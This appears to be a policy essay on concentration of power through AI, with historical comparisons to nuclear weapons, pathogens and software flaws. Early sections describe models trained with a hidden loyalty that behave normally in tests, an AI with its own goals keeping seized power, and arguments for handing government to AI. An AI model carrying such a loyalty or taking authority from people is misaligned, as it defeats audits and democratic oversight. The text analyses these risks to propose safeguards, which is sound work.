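Amodei feared that with autonomous weapons, a ruler would no longer need soldiers, who might refuse orders. Clerks can also obstruct a plotter by delaying or leaking orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, extends the argument to every job that a seizure of power requires. It concludes that a very small group, or even one person, could use sufficiently advanced AI to take over an established democracy.

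In the simplest route to seizing power, a head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally, whether or not the orders are lawful. Each replacement might look like an ordinary gain in efficiency, but it would also remove someone who could have refused an order. The leader could attempt a coup before automating the whole army, because small forces have carried out successful coups when the remaining troops stayed in their barracks.

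The head of an AI company, who has no army to automate, could instead give models a secret loyalty. The company would train a model to behave normally in every test but to obey the company's head once it was in a position to act. Armies and ministries would then install the model themselves. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, the model could also pass its loyalty on to later models, and few humans would be involved enough to notice.

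Davidson and colleagues' remaining concern is exclusive access. People who run or supervise a frontier project can use its best model before anyone else. Once AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability. The people with access could run vast numbers of copies of the model to plan strategy, persuade the public, break into computers and design weapons. Their opponents would have only weaker models to help them notice and respond. A plotter could also combine this route with the others, for example by using exclusive access to a hacking model to take control of another supplier's military robots.

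These scenarios depend on AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers with very little human help. A plotter who removed the people who might have disobeyed would depend completely on the AI, and if it had goals of its own, it could keep the power it had seized. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and lose control of the country to the AI.

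Davidson and colleagues propose different safeguards for each route. To prevent open replacement, they want AI in government and the armed forces to follow the law instead of any one person. Models should refuse to help anyone with a coup, including the developer's own executives, and nobody should be able to obtain a version without these limits. To prevent secret loyalties, they want outside experts to audit models and how developers train them, and security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering. To prevent exclusive access, they want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, and governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

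The last of these safeguards conflicts with the argument for keeping the number of holders small. But giving a legislature, an auditor and a rival company access adds only a handful of holders, which may be enough to end a monopoly, whereas an open release adds millions. The audits face a harder problem, because nobody can yet prove that a model has no hidden loyalty. Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage if an audit missed one, as long as the suppliers did not build on the same model.

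The people who would have to adopt these rules are often the ones the rules would restrain. Davidson and colleagues think such leaders might still agree now, because none of them knows who will be ahead when the technology arrives. A chief executive who expects to come second has good reason to want limits on whoever comes first. That reason weakens once one project has a clear lead, so on this argument, the rules should be adopted early.

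### One national project or several

Access would be most exclusive if a country merged its leading AI developers into one national project. Supporters argue that a merger would end the race between domestic companies, which tempts each to cut corners on safety, and would leave fewer sets of weights for spies to steal. If five projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single project with equally good security. A government might also protect one site better than any company could.

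Opponents reply that the same merger would remove the only organisations able to check the project. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of a takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence. It recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and between countries. With several projects, anyone trying to seize power through one of them would face others with comparable models, which could detect an attack and help resist it.

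How much protection rival projects give depends on how close their capabilities are to the leader's. Competitors two months behind can probably resist the leading project if progress is slow, but if two months are enough for the leader to multiply its capabilities many times over, they may be no better able to resist than the general public. Several projects that all take orders from the same president would also fail together, for the reason given in the table above.

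The number of projects matters less than the number of independent people who would have to agree to misuse. A single project could have a board drawn from several branches of government, outside auditors with permanent posts, and a rule that no one person can direct its strongest model, while five companies could have none of these. But if a country merges its projects before designing the checks, the merged project's leaders may become powerful enough to refuse them. Keeping several projects would at least preserve the option of adding checks later, but it would also increase the risk of theft and the pressure to race.

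### Whether a ban would empower states

A ban on building superintelligence would seem to avoid the problem of who should control it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that developers could do so safely and controllably.

Critics object that a ban on superintelligence could leave a few states in control of it, because governments would have to enforce the ban. They would need to know who owns advanced chips and what every large data centre is running, and they would need the power to shut down those that broke the rules. Officials could use the same information against companies or political opponents they disliked. Governments might also exempt their own military or intelligence agencies. And if research were needed to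 show when superintelligence had become safe, the organisation permitted to do it could end up as the only one able to build superintelligence.

Advocates answer that the ban would bind governments as well as companies, so no state could legally gain the monopoly that critics fear. They also argue that enforcement could focus on chip factories and very large data centres, which are few and hard to hide. Such monitoring would be far narrower than the surveillance of whole populations discussed in Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Rival states would have reason to inspect one another closely, much as Madison wanted rival ambitions to check each other. Any new powers the inspectors gained would be small compared with those of a government that had superintelligence.

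The last reply is convincing only if the ban works. If it stops companies but not a secret state programme, it removes the state's competitors. The ban may also have to become more intrusive over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls roughly threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a project that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 40. Inspectors would then have to watch much smaller computers, or the ban would have to restrict research into more efficient methods. A ban that begins with a few hundred data centres therefore needs limits on what inspectors may see and do, written before they have a reason to ask for wider powers.

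### Trusting AI over people

Every arrangement so far leaves power with people who might abuse it. Some people who work on AI think that superintelligent systems will, or even should, take over many of society's decisions. Ruxandra Teslo wrote in *Handing over humanity* (2026), after moving to San Francisco, that many people there regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a leading AI developer told her that it was not his preferred future, but he saw no other once superintelligence existed, and it was better than everyone dying.

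Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 about what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take control. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He urged his audience to reject it. In November he published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, in his own name and not OpenAI's.

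The dispute became public on 25 November. Madison Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also collected public remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by rules derived from human values. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge,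 even if they made worse decisions.

Mills contrasted these remarks with statements by two rivals, neither of whom named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

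Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Amanda Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, and said that even if a central authority could decide faster, speed would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He favoured the second in many cases because it could save lives, but said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds more powerful AI without enough supervision.

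He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to Mills's follow-up report, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Ana Maria Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its reporting.

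The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, although Castro reported that Amodei pointed to other essays and interviews where he had argued for democratic oversight. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

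Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly oppose letting AI govern. Amodei's remarks about life-critical decisions are consistent with his denial as long as people can take those decisions back. The economy he described in his 2024 essay is harder to reconcile with that denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he presented it as one possibility, not a plan. Mills's unnamed sources are evidence of what some employees think, not of what Anthropic intends.

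Distrust of humans is an argument for handing power to AI. The risk that people in office will abuse their power adds up over time. If the chance of serious abuse is 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one case over twenty years is about 18 per cent. An AI with good and stable values would not grow corrupt in office, need money for its family or fear losing an election. Supporters also cite self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

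But trusting an AI ruler would also mean trusting its makers, because somebody has to train the system and decide what it should value, and that person could give it a secret loyalty. If there were, for example, a 5 per cent chance that the makers corrupt it and an independent 5 per cent chance that honest makers fail to give it the values they intended, the chance of at least one failure would be almost 10 per cent. The second risk is a technical one that a human ruler would not bring.

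The comparison with cars is also weak, because engineers can count crashes over millions of separate journeys, agree that a crash is bad, and withdraw a faulty version. A society that hands over its government gets one trial, its members disagree about what good government would achieve, and they may be unable to reverse the decision. Hurwicz's voters can remove a corrupt official only because they have kept the power to do so. An AI ruler would also come too late to solve some problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that agreements to share power may be feasible only before superintelligence exists.

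Hume's maxim need not apply only to humans. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. It argues that these systems already exercise power, but does not claim that they are persons. If that is right, distrust of humans is a reason to divide power more carefully, and giving an AI power that nobody could overrule would be as dangerous as giving it to a king.

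AI could still serve as one of several checks on power. A military system that refused to join a coup would replace some of the protection that disobedient soldiers once gave. It would need only the ability to refuse, so it couldn't rule anyone itself, and humans could still switch it off. But somebody would have to write down which orders it should refuse. If the head of state alone could change that list, the system would have the same superior as everyone else in the chain of command and would add almost no protection.

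## The historical record: nuclear weapons

Since July 1945 the United States has had to decide who may hold nuclear weapons. It has considered or tried many of the arrangements now proposed for AI, including voluntary secrecy, international ownership, and civilian and military custody.

### Keeping fission secret

Leo Szilard, the physicist in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, really did try to keep the chain reaction secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the attempt from letters, telegrams and interviews. In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was studying the question, and suggested that they might need to withhold results. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist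 at Columbia University, had already answered the same idea with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. In March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Szilard's circle then proposed a more practical scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support. Fermi and Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was likely, but they went along. Fermi said he would follow the majority.

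Joliot refused because he believed in open science, expected others to publish first, and needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power research. He also wrongly believed, from a news report, that an American laboratory had already announced the discovery. In April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. As in the unilateralist's curse, one refusal was enough to defeat the scheme. Fermi and Bohr were at least as sceptical of the bomb as Joliot, but they deferred to the group.

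The second attempt succeeded, after war had begun in Europe. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but complied when a senior colleague asked. German scientists later measured carbon, got the wrong answer, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen they could never get enough of. Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though its author had not realised this.

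In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step on that route, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist on a national research committee, wrote to journal editors and offered to have colleagues review every paper on fission. Within weeks his group controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. The scheme let authors keep their original submission dates and receive public credit later. The fall of France had changed many minds, but the scheme also depended on a few editors whom every author needed in order to publish.

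This secrecy slowed the spread of information about the bomb but did not last. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the bomb. In August 1945 the US government itself released Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an account of how the project had worked. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and was obsessed with secrecy, supported publication to justify the project's cost and to mark the limit of what could be made public. He wrongly believed that the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

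### The plan for an international owner

In March 1946 a group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report for the US State Department. They thought inspections alone could not stop countries from building bombs, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity with a military use. Countries could operate safer plants under licence. The authority would spread its facilities across several countries so that no one country would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

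Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a harsher version in June. His plan called for guaranteed punishment of violators, with no veto in the UN Security Council, and returned mining to private companies. It would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what uranium the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process before giving up anything important.

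Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months of a treaty taking effect, and would agree on controls afterwards. The Soviet Union argued that the talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 31 December the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

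Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Many American officials also doubted Soviet technical ability and expected the American monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Soviet records suggest that Stalin would have rejected a fairer offer too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The lesson for an international AI custodian is mostly about timing. By 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was building one, so each wanted the other to move first.

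### From civilian to military custody

Inside the United States, the dispute was over whether the military should hold the weapons it might have to use. The U.S. Department of Defense's declassified *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) covers two decades of that dispute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave all weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians, unless the president directed otherwise. Supporters of this arrangement feared that the military would make arbitrary decisions and respond too little to the public. They also expected scientists to cooperate more readily with civilians.

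In 1948 the armed services asked Truman to give them custody of the stockpile. They argued that one chain of command should control both troops and weapons, and that soldiers could not rely on a bomb they had never handled. The Commission's scientists replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. Truman refused in July, even though the Soviet Union had just blockaded Berlin. He cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangement and the world situation.

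Civilian custody was already limited in practice. At one storage site, the Commission had 11 employees, while about 500 military personnel guarded and maintained the weapons. But the Commission kept the removable nuclear capsules, without which the bombs of the time could not produce a nuclear explosion. In 1950, after the Korean War began, Truman let the military store bombs without capsules in Britain and on Guam.

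In April 1951 Truman approved the first transfer of nuclear capsules to the military, for a small number of weapons on Guam. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had learned indirectly that the military had asked for them, and by the time he reached the White House, Truman had already decided.

President Eisenhower later sent many more weapons to military bases but kept the most powerful in civilian custody. Stationing civilians on warships proved impractical, so from 1956 the Commission appointed ships' captains and base commanders as its custodians. Officers who held bombs for the armed forces were now also responsible for guarding the bombs from them. In 1959 Eisenhower ended this arrangement, giving the military custody of about 82 per cent of the stockpile.

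By 1966 the Commission was due to keep only 1,800 weapons, about 6 per cent of the total. Its chairman proposed giving them up, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson agreed in February 1967. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's history, missiles in silos and submarines had cut the time for operational decisions from hours to minutes, and separate civilian custody would have slowed the response too much.

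Officials gave up civilian custody of nuclear weapons in stages, usually to meet a military need that seemed urgent, until what remained did too little to be worth keeping. Civilian control survived in a weaker form. The president kept the authority to order the weapons' use, but from the late 1950s presidents also gave some senior commanders advance permission to use them in specified emergencies. An AI company that promises to keep a human or an outside body in the loop could face the same pressure if its rivals act faster without one.

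### Locks, pairs and inspectors

During the Cold War the United States placed nuclear bombs in 27 countries and territories, according to the National Security Archive's *United States Secretly Deployed Nuclear Bombs In 27 Countries and Territories* (1999). Some were for allied aircraft and missiles, so American custodians had to guard them from the same allied forces that were meant to fire them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, later called permissive action links, for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands in Europe. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) says the original motive was control over allies.

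Kennedy's order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), came with advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, from easiest to hardest:

1. stop a single psychotic individual
2. meet the legal and political requirements of US control
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or battle
4. make a stolen weapon unusable

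He thought the available locks would help greatly with the first and deter the third. The fourth would need a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. The programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. But a lock only moves trust to whoever has the code. Wiesner noted that commanders at any level could hold the code, and that releasing it in an emergency to the officer guarding the weapon would restore the old arrangement.

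The two-person rule protects weapons from people who already have access. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. Both must know the task well enough to notice a mistake. Officials check their background, health, personnel file and qualifications before certifying them, and review them periodically afterwards. Launching the Titan II missile also required two keys to be turned at once. The switches were too far apart for one person to reach both, according to an account quoted in *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018).

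These measures work best when the two people are independent, as the arithmetic of shared control suggests, and they restrain only people below the president. The Department of Defense wants a weapon that always detonates when the president authorises it and never otherwise, and US law doesn't require anyone else to agree to the order. Locks and paired guards therefore make the military more likely to obey a reckless president's order exactly.

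Between countries, the main check is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Unlike the authority proposed in 1946, it inspects nuclear material instead of owning it. Countries that have joined the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their material, and inspectors compare the declarations with measurements. For each plant they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

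The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and unannounced visits.

Accounting can still expose a false declaration. In 1992 the agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Accounting works less well when a country builds undeclared plants. Inspectors visited Iraq regularly before the 1991 Gulf War without discovering the extent of its secret weapons programme, and governments responded with an agreement that gives the agency wider access. North Korea later expelled the inspectors and built a bomb, which shows that inspectors can report a violation but cannot force a government to stop.

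### Accidents and false alarms

The US government officially lists 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons from 1950 to 1980. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. A safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Accidents in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. In 1980 a technician in Arkansas dropped a socket that punctured a Titan II missile, which later exploded and threw its warhead out of the silo.

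None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion. In several of the early ones, the bomb had no capsule in it. The US design standard now allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a weapon will detonate in any credible accident, but 32 accidents are far too few to confirm such a figure. Even if each had carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none.

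Custodians also lost track of working weapons. In August 2007 a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. For about 36 hours nobody realised that the warheads were missing. The Air Force required checks at several points that should have caught the error. But adding another check helps little if everyone relies on the previous one, and people at each point skipped a check or assumed that someone else had done it.

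False alarms were potentially more dangerous, because leaders might have had only minutes to respond. In November 1979 data from a training exercise entered the live US warning system and looked like a massive Soviet attack. A faulty computer chip caused further alarms in June 1980. In September 1983 sunlight reflected from clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov dismissed it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and aides activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch, but the message had not reached the operators.

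Historians disagree about how close these incidents came to war. In the American cases, officers compared the alarm with other sensors and found no missiles. Petrov had less evidence and relied partly on his judgement that a real attack would involve more than five missiles. Fully automated retaliation would have removed that judgement.

### What one surviving history can prove

Governments have shown far more restraint with nuclear weapons than many people expected at the start of the nuclear age. No country has used one in war since August 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do now. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them.

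The record is less reassuring about trusting a single holder. The United States used two bombs within four weeks of its first test, when it was at war and nobody could retaliate with nuclear weapons. It did not use another during the remaining four years of its monopoly. After that, nuclear states may have held back from using their weapons as much because they feared retaliation as because the weapons had good custodians.

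Eighty-one years without nuclear war are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the chance of war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding it. At 3 per cent a year, that chance would have been about 8 per cent. The record therefore makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it is consistent with both a safe system and one that carried a 1 per cent annual risk. There is also a selection effect, because anyone alive to examine the record will find no war that killed everyone, however likely such a war was.

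Zaidi and Dafoe treat the negotiations of the 1940s as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people made decisions along the way, which is more informative than the final result. For example, the gradual loss of civilian custody shows how one safeguard failed, whatever role luck played in preventing war. The small number of nuclear states is harder to explain, because treaties, American protection of allies and the difficulty of making bomb material all changed the incentives at the same time.

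The comparison with AI is weakest for safeguards that depend on nuclear weapons being physical objects.

| Safeguard | Why it works for nuclear weapons | What changes with a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | Theft leaves less plutonium behind | A thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place |
| Coded locks | A thief would have to rebuild complex hardware | Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its restrictions |
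| Two-person rule | The weapon stays under guard | Two people can guard the original, but not copies elsewhere |
| Inspections | Making bomb material needs specialised plants | Data centres also run ordinary services, and a finished model fits on a few drives |

Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development and that AI has much greater commercial value than nuclear technology had in the 1940s. They also note that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. Rivals may therefore have less reason to accept parity.

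Nuclear safeguards apply best to AI when the developer keeps the model's weights on its own guarded machines. It can then screen the staff involved and require two approvals for access.

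## The historical record: pathogens, hacking tools and spyware

Pathogens and software are more like a model's weights than a bomb is, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The people and institutions holding them have had trouble with insiders, accidents, theft, and approved customers who used a tool against people it was never meant to target.

### Publishing the H5N1 experiments

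The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two teams altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Their papers were an information hazard, because knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain but could also help someone build one.

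The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed the papers that autumn. It wanted to make public that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, which had been uncertain, but recommended leaving out the details needed to repeat the work. The advice was not binding, but according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

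In March 2012 the board met again, read revised versions, questioned both scientists and heard a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The board's test, set out in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), was that scientists should publish freely unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm soon, or the possible harm is too great for any benefit to justify.

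The majority thought Fouchier's revised paper passed. They believed the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The revised paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, a point that *Science* also stressed in a statement quoted in CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could improve bird flu monitoring. Members also feared that other countries would stop sharing data if the United States appeared to be withholding public health information.

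An expert board can make a decision legitimate even when its members disagree about the facts. The six dissenters had the same manuscript as the majority but reached the opposite conclusion. To them, the modified viruses appeared as dangerous as the original strain, and they thought the paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because natural viruses might evolve differently and existing monitoring could not detect a fast-spreading strain in time.

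Both groups wanted a way to share sensitive results only with people who had a legitimate need for them. No such system existed, and the NSABB noted that building one would raise difficult legal questions. Without one, the practical choice was to publish the results or withhold them from everyone.

CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch government was also using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, even after the NIH had accepted the board's advice. The Dutch soon granted a licence, and both papers appeared by the end of June. Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused similar experiments, and they extended the pause while governments reviewed safety rules. All these decisions came after the viruses had been made, and the board itself recommended that in future officials should identify such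 risks before an experiment begins.

### The anthrax letters

Withholding a paper does not stop people who already have the pathogen from using it. In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Around 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution, and one mail centre in Washington stayed shut for over two years.

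The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) attributes the 2001 anthrax attacks to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In 2007 investigators traced the spores to a single batch, which Ivins had created and maintained in a flask. They then ruled out everyone else with access to it. They had earlier focused on Steven Hatfill, a former Fort Detrick researcher, but cleared him after establishing that he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the case against him.

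The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to examine the science. In its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), the council's committee concluded that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask as the original source but did not prove it. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently, and investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility. If the spores did descend from the flask, someone must have grown them at least once more. The committee did not review the rest of the evidence and gave no opinion on anyone's guilt.

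Investigators also depended on the people they were investigating. To find the source, the FBI collected samples of the strain from laboratories around the world, including one from Ivins that was later disputed. The laboratories prepared the samples themselves, and the National Research Council found that the instructions were too imprecise to ensure they all did so the same way.

A court-ordered panel, mostly of psychiatrists, later examined how Ivins had come to work with anthrax. The panel concluded that decades of mental problems should have barred him from a security clearance and from dangerous pathogens, Lawfare reported. According to CBS News' *Panel*, he had left his psychiatric history off medical forms, and background investigators had not followed up on the clues he did give them. CBS News also reported that the army granted him a clearance in September 2004, three years after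 the attacks, and did not require periodic reinvestigation until 2009.

The panel had hindsight, since it started with a man the FBI had already named. Most people with a psychiatric history are not dangerous, and a rule that excluded all of them would give staff a reason to avoid treatment or hide it. The missed clues are better evidence that the process was weak than that anyone could reliably identify the next attacker.

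### Accidents in laboratories

People with honest intentions also let pathogens escape. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on journals, databases and news reports in three languages. It reports 309 infections among people who worked or studied in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. Procedural errors, such as poor training, the wrong protective equipment or careless handling of specimens, caused 69 per cent of the infections.

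A few escapes caused most of the harm. In 2019 a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that normally comes from livestock. That was 34 times as many people as in all the laboratory infections in the review combined. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from an institute in Beijing, exposing 747 people and causing 11 cases. In 2014 staff moving laboratories at the NIH found old vials of smallpox virus in cold storage. The institution holding the vials had not known they were there, much as the US Air Force did not know for 36 hours that six of its warheads were missing.

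These counts are a poor guide to how often accidents happen. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections and China for 11, probably more because of differences in reporting than in safety. Over half of the cases come from nine online reports, and one outbreak of salmonella in American teaching and clinical laboratories accounts for 109. Blacksell and colleagues warn that the published cases could be "the tip of the iceberg". Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents at all.

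*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, covers 2000 to 2024 and counts 712 infections. Three extra years can hardly account for more than twice as many cases, which suggests that the total depends heavily on how researchers search. No one knows how many hours people spend handling pathogens worldwide, so even a complete count would not give a rate.

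### What licences check

The United States tightened its licensing of dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters. Laboratories must register with the government before they can hold an officially listed pathogen or toxin, and they must admit inspectors and report any theft, loss or release. Anyone given access must first pass an FBI check of criminal, immigration and other records.

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, according to its *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* (2025). The program had 8,902 people with active risk assessments. It received no reports of theft and nine of loss. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors. Laboratories also filed 273 reports of releases, none of which caused illness or spread outside the laboratory.

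This is a good record, and licensing may be partly responsible. Blacksell and colleagues found far fewer infections with the more dangerous classes of pathogen, and suggest that strict rules may be one reason, partly because they limit how many people handle these pathogens. The absence of reported thefts is less reassuring, because a scientist could take a trace of bacteria from a flask and grow more elsewhere, and a check of the stock would show nothing missing.

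Checking records can reveal a conviction but not a new grievance. It also would not have uncovered the forgotten smallpox vials, because inspectors start from the laboratory's own inventory. Licensing covers only listed pathogens, and Salmonella, which caused the most infections in the review, does not require a licence.

### Deciding whether to keep a software flaw

The agency that wants to exploit a software flaw is often the one that decides who learns about it. When the US National Security Agency (NSA) finds an unknown flaw in a common program, it can tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The government makes this choice through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

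The White House published the current rules for disclosing software flaws or keeping them secret in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies. Some of these agencies, such as the CIA, have reasons to keep flaws secret, while others, such as the Commerce Department, represent people an attack would hurt. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence or police work against how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether a repair would reach users. If members cannot agree, they vote. At least once a year, the board reviews each flaw it has kept secret.

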